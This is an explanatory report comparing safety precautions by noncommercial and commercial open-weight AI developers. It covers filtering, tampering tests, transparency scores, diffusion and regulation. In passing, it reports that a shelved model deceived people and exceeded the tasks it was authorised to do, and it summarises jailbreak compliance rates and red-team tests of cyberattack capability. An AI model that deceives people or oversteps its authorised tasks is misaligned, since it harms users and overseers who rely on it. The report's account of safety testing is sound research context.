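The risk is that developers will use filtering, a partial safeguard, as an excuse. The AI Security Institute notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. In a discussion O'Brien started on the forum LessWrong, one participant worried that companies were treating it as a robust solution. Another asked which companies those were, having seen little about filtering from developers of open models.

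### Why EleutherAI was in a position to do this

EleutherAI says such a simple idea went untested for so long partly because few academics or nonprofits can afford to train models from scratch. Companies can, but they avoid describing their training data because rivals would learn from it and copyright owners might sue. EleutherAI had published its data since 2021 and had already faced one such lawsuit, so it had little reason left for secrecy. Stella Biderman came up with the original idea.

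This supports a modest version of the claim about profit, since a commercial interest in secrecy had kept some useful safety research out of public view. But Anthropic published its own study of filtering on 19 August 2025, a week after Oxford's announcement. EleutherAI's contribution was to release its models and code publicly, so that anyone could check the result or try to break it.

EleutherAI had outside help. CoreWeave again donated computing, this time for the filters, and the tampering tests ran on a British public supercomputer. The division of work was also useful, because Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI led the filtering while Casper, at a government institute, led the attempts to defeat it. Connor Leahy had no partner to test his own copy of GPT-2 when he misjudged it in 2019.

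The group was also more careful with this release than it had been with the Pile. It published the models, including the unfiltered one, because stronger open models were already available, but it withheld the documents its filter had removed.

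## How noncommercial developers' precautions compare with companies'

EleutherAI published more safety research on its filtered models than most companies have published for an open release, but one favorable example is weak evidence about noncommercial developers in general. It is fairer to compare them with companies that released similar models at about the same time, which is possible for two periods. In 2022, several developers published language models in the style of GPT-3. In 2025 and 2026, universities, nonprofits and a European consortium released models around the same time as open models from OpenAI and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

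### Four language models from 2022

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Who could get the weights | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | Anyone | Any |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | Anyone | Any except 13 listed uses |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | Researchers who applied | Noncommercial research |
| Galactica | Meta | 120 billion | Anyone | Noncommercial |

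OPT-175B is the best match for BLOOM, because both were the size of GPT-3 and performed about as well. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, let academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society apply for the largest version. Anyone could download the smaller versions, which eventually went up to 66 billion parameters. They shared the models for a reason close to EleutherAI's, that outsiders who can only rent a model cannot properly study its faults.

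Meta's safety tests, which covered hate speech, bias and toxicity, also resembled BigScience's. OPT-175B was better than GPT-3 at recognising racist and sexist statements, but it preferred the stereotype in 69.5% of sentence pairs, compared with 67.2% for GPT-3; a model with no preference would score 50%. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to differences in the training text, and concluded that such models were still "premature for commercial deployment". Like BigScience, Meta published no test of whether its model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer.

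The main difference was that Meta's application form let it turn people away, which BigScience could not do. Meta gave up little by restricting access, since it had no plans to sell the model, and the noncommercial licence stopped competitors from selling it. The form offered only modest protection because BigScience soon released BLOOM, a model of the same size, to everyone. Meta had also been inconsistent about size. It had already published a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, although this was a sparse model, which uses only a small part of its network for each word.

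BigScience took more care than Meta over its training text. It had asked some owners for permission, while Meta took much of its text from the Pile, EleutherAI's dataset. Meta left out several parts of the Pile, including the pirated books, saying that these parts made training unstable or were otherwise unsuitable. Copyright was probably not Meta's main worry, since it used the same books to train its first Llama model a year later.

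Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica on 15 November 2022, six months after releasing OPT-175B. It had trained the model on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works, and presented it as a tool that could summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. Users quickly got Galactica to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, including an article on the history of bears in space, and Meta closed the demonstration within three days. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people had been casually misusing it.

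Meta took down Galactica's public demo, the only part it still controlled. The weights stayed online, so anyone with enough hardware could still produce fake science, while people without it could no longer see what the model got wrong. Meta had tested Galactica for bias and toxicity, but a few days of public use exposed the more obvious problem that readers would believe the model's false claims.

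Meta restricted access to OPT-175B but later let anyone download Galactica, a difference that a profit motive cannot explain. The two noncommercial groups also differed, since BigScience forbade harmful uses of its model and EleutherAI did not. Four models are too few to calculate a meaningful correlation, but precautions differed at least as much within each kind of developer as between the two kinds.

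### Scores for transparency

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they had made public. For Hugging Face, it assessed BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM that BigScience had fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the index allows a rare direct comparison between a noncommercial model and companies' models.

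| Subject | BLOOMZ | Meta's Llama 2 | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenAI's GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Labour used to prepare the data | 86% | 29% | 14% | 14% |
| Training methods | 100% | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Risks | 0% | 57% | 14% | 57% |
| Measures to reduce risks | 0% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Rules on use | 20% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Total out of 100 | 53 | 54 | 47 | 48 |

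SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Meta's Llama 2 ranked first, one point ahead of BigScience's BLOOMZ. Despite the close scores, BigScience had disclosed more than any company about where its text came from and who had worked on it, but Meta and OpenAI had disclosed far more about dangers.

The zeros for BLOOMZ probably exaggerate the gap. BigScience had published the chip count and carbon emissions for BLOOM's training, yet BLOOMZ scored only 14% on computing. The scorers seem to have given little credit for documents about the original model, and BigScience's bias tests were in those documents. Some companies also scored poorly. Stability AI scored 0% on measures to reduce risks, and Amazon, which had more money than almost anyone, scored 0% on risks and 20% on measures to reduce them. None of the ten developers had evaluated several kinds of deliberate misuse.

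Transparency is also different from caution. A developer gets a point for describing a risk even if it does nothing to address that risk, and EleutherAI's frank account of the pirated books in the Pile would have earned points too.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the second edition, published in May 2024, gave its highest score to StarCoder, from the BigCode collaboration. StarCoder got 85 points, against an average of 58. This time developers submitted their own reports, and on average they revealed information on more than 16 questions that they had not answered publicly before. BigCode had the support of two companies, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, which a loose group of volunteers would have lacked when preparing a report.

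The most recent edition covers only companies. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that the average score had fallen to about 41, partly because the questions had changed. Releasing a model's weights no longer implied openness about anything else. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Wan and colleagues concluded that transparency depended mostly on how much priority a company gave it, since companies under similar pressures behaved very differently.

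### Noncommercial releases in 2025 and 2026

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the nonprofit that helped build Grover in 2019, now makes the Olmo language models. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3*, it published the whole "model flow" in November 2025 so that researchers can trace the finished model back through each stage of training to the data.

Ai2 also tested for danger more directly than BigScience had. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, can be jailbroken or relies on stereotypes. It also includes WMDP, the wider test of hazardous knowledge from which EleutherAI took its biology questions. During development, Ai2 averaged ten such measures into one score. If a new version answered ten percentage points more of the hazardous questions correctly, the score would fall by only one point, and slightly better refusals could cancel the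 fall. That is a weakness in an open model, because anyone who downloads it can train away the refusals and keep the knowledge. Ai2 also reported the safety benchmarks in separate tables, so an attentive reader can check for such a change.

The team that built the Swiss model Apertus had different worries. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team, from EPFL, ETH Zurich, the national supercomputing centre and several other institutions, left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even where the pages had been copied before the owner objected. They also filtered out personal and toxic material, and excluded a fraction of the words from the training signal, which makes it harder for a model to memorise passages word for word. The project's advisers included Florian Tramèr, who studies how to extract training data from models, and two people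 from the law firm Vischer.

The Apertus team planned to handle requests for the removal of personal data after release by adding them to an output filter, and it advised users to download the latest filter every six months. No filter existed when the model came out in September 2025, and nobody can force users to install one. Still, most open developers had not tried anything similar.

Marin, a project led from Stanford University, relies on openness as its safeguard. Linåker and colleagues describe how its contributors propose changes in public and review one another's code, as in open source software. An outsider can therefore object to an experiment before anyone runs it. But the public would see any dangerous result at the same time as the developers.

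The newest of these releases is Prelude 9B, which the EU-funded consortium OpenEuroLLM published on 3 December 2026. It came with the code, the training logs, the test results and the training data for every phase but the last. According to KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026), the model card also includes the summary of training data that the EU's AI Act requires, so part of this disclosure was mandatory.

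OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* states that nobody had aligned the model or filtered it for safety. The model has no refusal behavior, and the consortium warns against using it as a chatbot without further training and safeguards. This honest warning is useful to a hospital or school that might otherwise install the model, but it does not hinder anyone who wants a model without refusals.

OpenEuroLLM was already publishing intermediate versions of Prelude in July 2026, while the model was still training, so there was no single release decision at which a bad result could have stopped it. Each version came with 144 sample completions, made from four openings such as "The capital of France is" in each of 36 languages. The consortium called this a "lightweight smoke test", a quick check that the model wrote coherent text. Ordinary benchmarks came later, when several versions were already available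 for anyone to download.

### Open releases from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, underwent the most demanding test in either group. The company had postponed their release in July for more safety checks. Its researchers then reported a test of what a malicious user could do after downloading the larger model. They trained it to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking, and let it browse the web for the biology questions.

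The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both subjects. The altered model was slightly better at biology than existing open models. An internal safety group reviewed the results before the release. The test was strong because it measured what other people could make from the weights, and a bad result could have stopped the release. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the test and judged the outcome, and it did not publish the training data.

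DeepSeek was less forthcoming when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. In September, *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper with more about safety, after reviewers asked for it. DeepSeek rated R1's own safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with a separate filtering system, which anyone who downloads the weights can leave out. Also in September, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI belongs to the government of a rival country, but that alone can't explain such a large difference.

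Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the clearest case of a company releasing a capable model with weak safeguards. Moonshot began offering the 2.8-trillion-parameter model through its own service in mid-July 2026 and promised to release its weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In their tests, K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to attack computers.

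UK AISI and CAISI had K3 attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished in one of ten attempts. The previous best open model averaged 11 steps, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5 with their safeguards switched off. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did about half the time. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the institutes concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems.

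The institutes could publish their findings but had no power to delay the release of the weights, and Moonshot went ahead with it. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes licence terms that protect the company's business by requiring large hosting firms to make a separate agreement and successful products to display its brand.

Moonshot also had a commercial reason to go ahead with an early release, as critics of the profit motive would predict. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because it lacked computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other firms could serve the customers Moonshot had to turn away, and the licence would oblige the largest of those firms to negotiate with it.

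| Model | Disclosed besides the weights | Main safety work that the developer made public |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Data, code and intermediate versions | Tests of refusals, jailbreaks, bias and hazardous knowledge |
| Apertus (Swiss universities) | Data and code | Removal of personal and toxic text; protection against memorisation |
| Marin (Stanford) | The whole research process | Public review of plans and code |
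| Prelude 9B (OpenEuroLLM) | Most data, code and logs | Warning against use as a chatbot |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Test results | Attempts to make the model as dangerous as possible |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | Training method | Safety tests, described fully eight months after release |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Technical report | Safeguards that did not stop cyberattacks in government tests |

The noncommercial developers were more open about data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative requires. It praised the Swiss consortium for publishing everything.

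The table's comparison of safety tests is less fair to companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot than it looks, because they may have run tests that they kept private, while a project such as Marin does nearly all its work in public. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of methods for evaluating language models, recommends allowing for a similar difference in how much outsiders can observe when comparing open and closed models. Outsiders cannot always fill the gap by testing the models themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that some major open-weight developers use legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith safety research.

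### The model OpenAI shelved

Companies sometimes abandon a product for safety reasons. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks they had authorised.

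The strongest example of a developer withholding its work comes from a company. No noncommercial developer has withheld a finished model of comparable importance. Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was weaker than models already available, and EleutherAI's secret techniques were, by Leahy's account, ideas rather than a model.

OpenAI's motives for cancelling the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra were probably mixed. Customers do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so the model may have been a poor product as well as a dangerous one. The company also lost only some time, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The decision still counts as caution, because someone with authority acted on a bad test result and stopped a planned launch. Developers of open weights need that kind of test even more, because they cannot withdraw a model after launch.

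### Were the models too weak to need much testing?

On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released five base models for people who study how language models learn. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*. Kimi K3 has a thousand times as many parameters as that model and about three hundred times as many as Prelude. Parameters are only a rough guide to ability, but differences of this size matter, and testing whether Olmicro could break into a company's network would not be worthwhile.

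Companies' open models were much closer to the best in the world than noncommercial developers' models were. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites results in which a DeepSeek model from December 2025 scored higher than GPT-5 on many reasoning tests. By September 2026, Mozilla put open models about four months behind closed ones. Much of the difference in testing may therefore come from how capable the models were rather than from the developers' motives. A university that publishes a small base model without testing whether it could help someone make weapons may have correctly judged that the danger was low.

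Among capable models, capability does not predict how carefully developers treat them. Kimi K3 was far more capable than gpt-oss, but its developer showed less sign of having prepared for its misuse. OPT-175B and BLOOM were about equally capable, but only OPT-175B required people to apply for access. A developer also has to do some testing to know that its model is weak. Leahy learned this in 2019, when he wrongly believed that his copy of GPT-2 matched the original.

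Noncommercial groups' language models have been weak enough that there has rarely, if ever, been a strong case for keeping a finished one private. Their record therefore shows how they behave when the stakes are fairly low, and only hints at what they would do with a model as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What the developers were afraid of

Noncommercial groups differed widely in the risks they addressed. BigScience concentrated on discrimination and neglected languages, and the Apertus team on privacy, copyright and the law. EleutherAI's members feared that people would lose control of AI, while LAION gave too little thought to abuse images. Because all four groups were noncommercial, that status cannot explain the differences between them.

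People's beliefs also help explain choices that otherwise look odd. Percy Liang, who leads Marin, clearly cares about misuse, since he helped write the statement condemning Yannic Kilcher's bots and co-wrote every edition of the transparency index. But someone who thinks secrecy is a large part of the problem will naturally build an open laboratory and regard publishing each experiment as a safety measure. Martin Jaggi, one of the three leads of Apertus, later co-wrote DETER, the study that made filtered medical knowledge harder to restore.

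Developers' beliefs predicted what they were careful about better than how careful they were. EleutherAI feared catastrophe but still released GPT-J for any use, and two equally worried developers can reach opposite decisions. Beliefs are also hard to measure separately from conduct. If a careless release is itself taken as evidence that its developer was not worried enough, no release can disprove the claim that worry leads to caution.

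### Who paid for the computing

EleutherAI's history is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how resources affect precautions. It published its largest model in 2022, when it was a group of volunteers using borrowed chips. By the time it published its filtered models in 2025, it had paid staff, grants and a government partner, and its precautions had improved a great deal. It was noncommercial throughout and still favored open models. But AI models' abilities and the methods available for testing them had also changed, among other things, so money does not explain all of the improvement.

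Most support for noncommercial AI, however, goes to training rather than to testing, such as having an office of specialists try to misuse a model for several weeks. Marin uses chips that Google lends to researchers through the same programme that supplied Leahy and the Brown students in 2019. The US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA promised Ai2 $152 million in 2025 for open models. Prelude was trained on 1,024 graphics chips in a European public supercomputer, and OpenEuroLLM (2026) had secured time on four such machines but said it would need more.

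The sponsors usually want a public result as well. CoreWeave made EleutherAI promise to publish its weights, and the French state paid for BLOOM because researchers had proposed an open model. A university that received public computing for an open model and then withheld it would have to explain why. Sponsors like these can press for release much as investors do, though they are less likely to care whether the model comes out a month before a rival's.

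Money alone does not produce caution. Meta could afford any test it wanted when it released the Galactica demonstration, and Moonshot had the means to strengthen K3's safeguards or delay releasing the weights. Some precautions also cost very little. In 2021, LAION could have asked child-safety organisations for their lists of known abuse images, as it did three years later.

Of the four factors, profit is the weakest guide to caution, because companies ran the most demanding test, on gpt-oss, but also had some of the weakest safeguards. Capability is a better guide to whether a developer needs precautions than to whether it takes them. Resources are the best guide to who takes expensive precautions, but only when someone in charge already believes in the danger. OpenAI, a company, had both the resources and the belief when it tried to turn gpt-oss into a weapon. So did two nonprofits, EleutherAI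 when it trained its filtered models and the Arc Institute when it left viruses out of Evo 2's training data. In 2021, EleutherAI had believed in the danger but lacked the resources. Moonshot had resources in 2026 but gave little public sign of believing in the danger.

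## How far these groups sped up the spread of models

Noncommercial groups could have sped up the spread of AI by publishing finished models, supplying other developers with data, software and methods, or removing the means to restrict a model. How much each of these mattered depends on what would have happened without the groups. If a company was about to publish a better model anyway, a volunteer release a month earlier changed little.

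### How long GPT-3 took to spread

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, measures the spread of GPT-3 by following it and eight similar models. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. Google's sister company DeepMind had a better model within seven months but kept it private. Outsiders first got the weights of a model as good as GPT-3 after 23 months, when Meta, also a company, released OPT-175B to researchers in May 2022.

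| | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | OPT-175B (Meta) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including trial runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These estimates have wide margins (the final run for GPT-3 may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $33 million), but the cost clearly fell. Meta used newer chips that could be up to six times as efficient, and it could draw on methods and software that other developers had published since 2020.

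Computing was still the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Cottier estimated that a developer with $10 million for computing needed only about four people with some experience of training large models. A budget of $2 million left so little room for failed runs that only the top three to seven laboratories could have built such a model. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, volunteer group, very small company or state laboratory had built a model of this class on its own. EleutherAI had tried but stopped at a ninth of the size. BigScience succeeded with BLOOM, but it had a state supercomputer and a company's staff.

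Cottier also ranked the factors that had made such models easier to build. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities came first, then sponsored computing, then free software for training large models. Noncommercial groups supplied little of this. The publicity came from OpenAI and its customers, CoreWeave and the French state sponsored the computing, and the most widely used software came from NVIDIA and Microsoft. EleutherAI and BigScience were mostly beneficiaries of these factors, and Meta also benefited from the free software.

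### How much earlier people got a model

EleutherAI's lead over other public models lasted about a year, and BLOOM's was shorter. Meta had already offered OPT-175B to researchers who applied, and Cottier thought that hundreds to thousands of people could qualify. Two months later, BLOOM gave everyone else access to a model of this class. In March 2023 somebody leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama models, which were better and far cheaper to run, so BLOOM brought unrestricted access forward by about eight months.

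Cottier's figures also suggest how much someone with bad intentions could have gained from those eight months. Running BLOOM on rented chips for a day would cost about $240 and produce 150 million words. The same amount of text from GPT-3 through OpenAI's API would cost about $4,000, and OpenAI could monitor the customer's activity. Generating the equivalent of 1% of all tweets for a year would cost a propagandist about $160,000 for computing and $250,000 for programmers. A government could easily afford that, but a lone troublemaker could not. No campaign on that scale using BLOOM has come to light.

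The effect was probably stronger for images, since LAION's data helped Stable Diffusion reach the public within five months of OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

Companies have led the development of open-weight models since 2023. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) listed 18 key open-weight models released between February 2023 and August 2026, all from companies. He listed BLOOM, EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's Olmo separately, as models that mattered for research. Lambert had helped build Olmo, so he had no reason to play down its importance.

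### Who makes the models that people download

Download counts seem at first to contradict this. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day for each model and classified the developers of the most popular models by type.

| Type of developer | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
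|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Nonprofits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

Companies' share of downloads fell by almost half, but the combined share of universities and nonprofits barely changed, from about 14% before 2023 to 15% in 2025. Individuals and online communities gained the difference, and Hugging Face (2026) notes that they mostly compress, adapt and redistribute models that others trained. Three groups doing this work accounted for more than 22% of the downloads of recent models. One of them, lmstudio-community, offers versions of other developers' models for the desktop program LM Studio.

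Repackaging spreads models to people who could never run the originals, for example by compressing them to fit on a laptop, and the people who do this work usually earn nothing from it. But these volunteers work on weights that a company has already published, so the company made the decision that matters most for safety.

More recent figures, which cover only language models, show the same dependence on companies. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 942.1 million times by March 2026. Ai2, the most prominent nonprofit developer, had 14.8 million downloads, though that count began only in August 2025. Qwen gained about 617 million downloads between September 2025 and March 2026, more than forty times Ai2's total.

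One noncommercial model, a version of Pythia with 160 million parameters, had 13.4 million downloads by May 2026, the eighth-highest total for language models with fewer than a billion parameters. But Lambert and Brand point out that many downloads of such small models come from automatic software tests rather than from people, so the total is a poor measure of the model's influence. The model is also far too weak to be much use to a spammer.

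OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, gives a better idea of what people use for work. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most text there in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't need it.

### How far open models lag behind

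Open models' lag behind closed ones shows how long a company can keep a new ability to itself. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of about four months using a broad index of abilities.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days each open model's weights came out after the first public closed model that scored at least as well. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. Earlier flagships had similar lags of 71 days for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. The lag varies considerably across these releases, with no obvious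 trend. It would be longer if it included models that companies use internally before releasing them.

The lag may be longer for dangerous abilities. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for cyberattacks. Defenders therefore have roughly half a year to repair software before anyone can download a model with the same attacking skill.

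None of these figures is based on a noncommercial model. If every university, nonprofit and volunteer group had stopped publishing language models in 2024, the lag would probably be about the same today, apart from any effect of what companies learned from their work.

### The diffusion cascade

That exception could be large, because a developer can speed up the spread of a model without publishing one. Cottier describes a "diffusion cascade", in which the spread of datasets, smaller models, software and methods leads to the spread of the model itself. Each of these saves the next developer some work, until somebody has everything needed to build the model that the first company kept private.

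For example, EleutherAI's volunteers helped Meta match GPT-3, though they never matched it themselves. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper showed that a much larger model was worth building. NVIDIA published code for training one across many chips, and EleutherAI adapted that code and published the Pile. Meta then used some of the Pile and some of NVIDIA's code to build OPT-175B, and shared the result.

Meta was not the only company to use the Pile.

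| Company | Model | How it used the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and NVIDIA | Megatron-Turing NLG, 530 billion parameters (2021) | Much of its training text |
| Yandex | YaLM, 100 billion parameters (2022) | About a quarter of its training text |
| Cerebras | Cerebras-GPT, up to 13 billion parameters (2023) | All of its training text |
| Bloomberg | BloombergGPT, 50 billion parameters (2023) | Part of its general text, alongside financial documents |
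| Meta | Llama, up to 65 billion parameters (2023) | The collection of pirated books |
| Apple | OpenELM, up to 3 billion parameters (2024) | A version without duplicates, as one source among several |

The Pile probably did not save the large companies much. Cottier estimated that collecting the raw text for GPT-3 cost about $660,000. Even if the Pile had spared Meta that whole sum, it would have saved only about a tenth of what Meta spent on computing for OPT-175B. Cottier concluded that data had not been a serious obstacle for anyone who could afford the chips. The study still recommends that developers stop publishing large new datasets and give researchers controlled access instead. That recommendation makes more sense when applied to datasets that help smaller companies. Cerebras, for instance, wanted to demonstrate the chips it makes, and a ready-made dataset let it do so without hiring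 people to collect text.

EleutherAI's evaluation software, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, has lasted longer. It runs hundreds of standard tests with the same wording and scoring each time. Before it existed, two laboratories could give a model the same test and report different scores because they had worded the questions differently. From 2023, Hugging Face used it for a public ranking of open models, and EleutherAI lists NVIDIA and Cohere among the companies that have used it internally. It speeds up development because engineers can quickly tell whether a change has helped. But safety researchers also use it, and its tests include WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge.

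YaRN, a method for handling longer texts, may have helped companies most directly. Bowen Peng and three colleagues at EleutherAI, the University of Geneva and Nous Research published it in 2023. Nous Research was then largely a volunteer group and is now a company. Many language models track word order by rotating parts of each word's internal representation. The angle depends on the word's position, and some parts rotate more slowly than others. When a text is longer than any the model was trained on, the slower parts reach angles that did not occur in training, and the model's answers get much worse.

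YaRN squeezes the slow rotations back into the familiar range but leaves the fast ones unchanged, because the model uses them to tell neighbouring words apart. The model then needs a little further training, with about a tenth of the text that earlier methods required. Peng and colleagues used YaRN to extend Meta's Llama 2 from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000, roughly the length of a long novel. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot later used it in the models that brought open weights close to the frontier, and OpenAI used it in gpt-oss.

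### Did the leading laboratories gain anything?

EleutherAI had argued that its releases would do little for the organisations pushing hardest for more capable AI. Cottier's findings mostly support this. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, text and chips to build a model like GPT-3, but they had not realised how useful it would be until they read OpenAI's papers. Cottier thought that without those papers, another developer would have taken about six months to make the same discovery. DeepMind and Google learned nothing new on that point from a volunteer copy published a year or more later.

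The claim is less accurate for ideas. In each layer of a standard language model, one step gathers information from other words and a second step then processes the result. Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki built GPT-J to run the two steps side by side on the same input and add their outputs. Google adopted this arrangement for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model announced in April 2022, and its researchers credited GPT-J. They reported that it made training about 15% faster at large scale, which would have saved a little over a week on a run of about two months.

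So Google, a leading laboratory, did gain from a volunteer project, within a year and on its largest model. The gain was small compared with that from a new generation of chips, and Google might well have found the same shortcut itself. But EleutherAI's argument was about how far its models trailed the best ones, and a leading laboratory can still use a good idea from a weaker model. Companies that were catching up gained more because they could use the ideas, software and data together.

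### Which controls survive a public release

Publishing a model's weights also removes most of the ways to restrict its use.

| Control | What remains once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|
| Monitoring users and blocking abusers | Only what hosting services do on their own computers |
| Correcting or withdrawing the model | Nothing for copies that people already have |
| Releasing an equally capable model in stages | Very little, since people can use the public one |
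| A licence with forbidden uses | Legal action against users whom the rights holder can find |
| Removal from model-sharing sites | Some inconvenience for casual users |
| Limits on chips and rented computing | A real barrier for models that need many chips |
| Laws on what users may do | Full force, if the police can identify the user |

Limits on computing do more to prevent misuse of companies' models than of noncommercial ones. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each, which is more memory than a typical server with eight high-end chips has. Most people who want to use K3 therefore go through a hosting company, which can watch for abuse. GPT-J needs about 12 gigabytes, so people can run it at home on a good graphics card without a hosting company. However, a model that small was also much less dangerous.

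Export controls have a similar limit. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that they can still work after developers have lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. American export rules generally do not cover information already public. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on exporting model weights exempted published ones, and the Trump administration dropped the whole rule four months later.

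### Exemptions in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with lighter ones for developers of open-source models. A developer who publishes the weights and a description of the model under a free licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on it, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. In July 2023, EleutherAI and LAION joined Hugging Face, GitHub and two other organisations in asking European lawmakers for rules that open developers could follow.

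The exemption depends on how a developer releases a model and how capable it is, more than on whether the developer is a nonprofit. The European Commission's guidelines exclude models whose makers charge for access, or whose licences require large users to make a separate agreement, as Kimi K3's does. The exemption also ends if a model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the parameters times the training tokens. For the largest version of Apertus, the Swiss universities' model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

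6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴,

or 63% of the threshold. One of the largest noncommercial models is thus still exempt, but a successor twice as large would not be.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and has no exemption for open weights. It applies to developers who have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, sixteen times as many as Apertus took. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A nonprofit that trained such a model would still have to publish a report on it and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

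In both places, noncommercial developers escape the heaviest rules mainly because their models are small. That makes sense while small models are fairly harmless, but it would leave a gap if better methods made a dangerous model cheap to train. The revenue limit is harder to justify on safety grounds, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its maker's income.

### The 2026 debate in Washington

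In the United States, the argument over open weights has been mainly about Chinese companies. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios reported that officials were considering ways to discourage American firms from using Chinese models. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises that report, the options included regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and security warnings. In 2025, the Commerce Department also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a government licence to access their technology.

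Technology companies objected to restrictions, and a group of 25 signed an open letter arguing that American leadership depended on open models, as Prior (2026) reported in *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI*. Many such companies have a commercial interest in open models, since free models increase demand for chips and cloud computing, much as copies of GPT-2 served as advertising for Google's chips in 2019.

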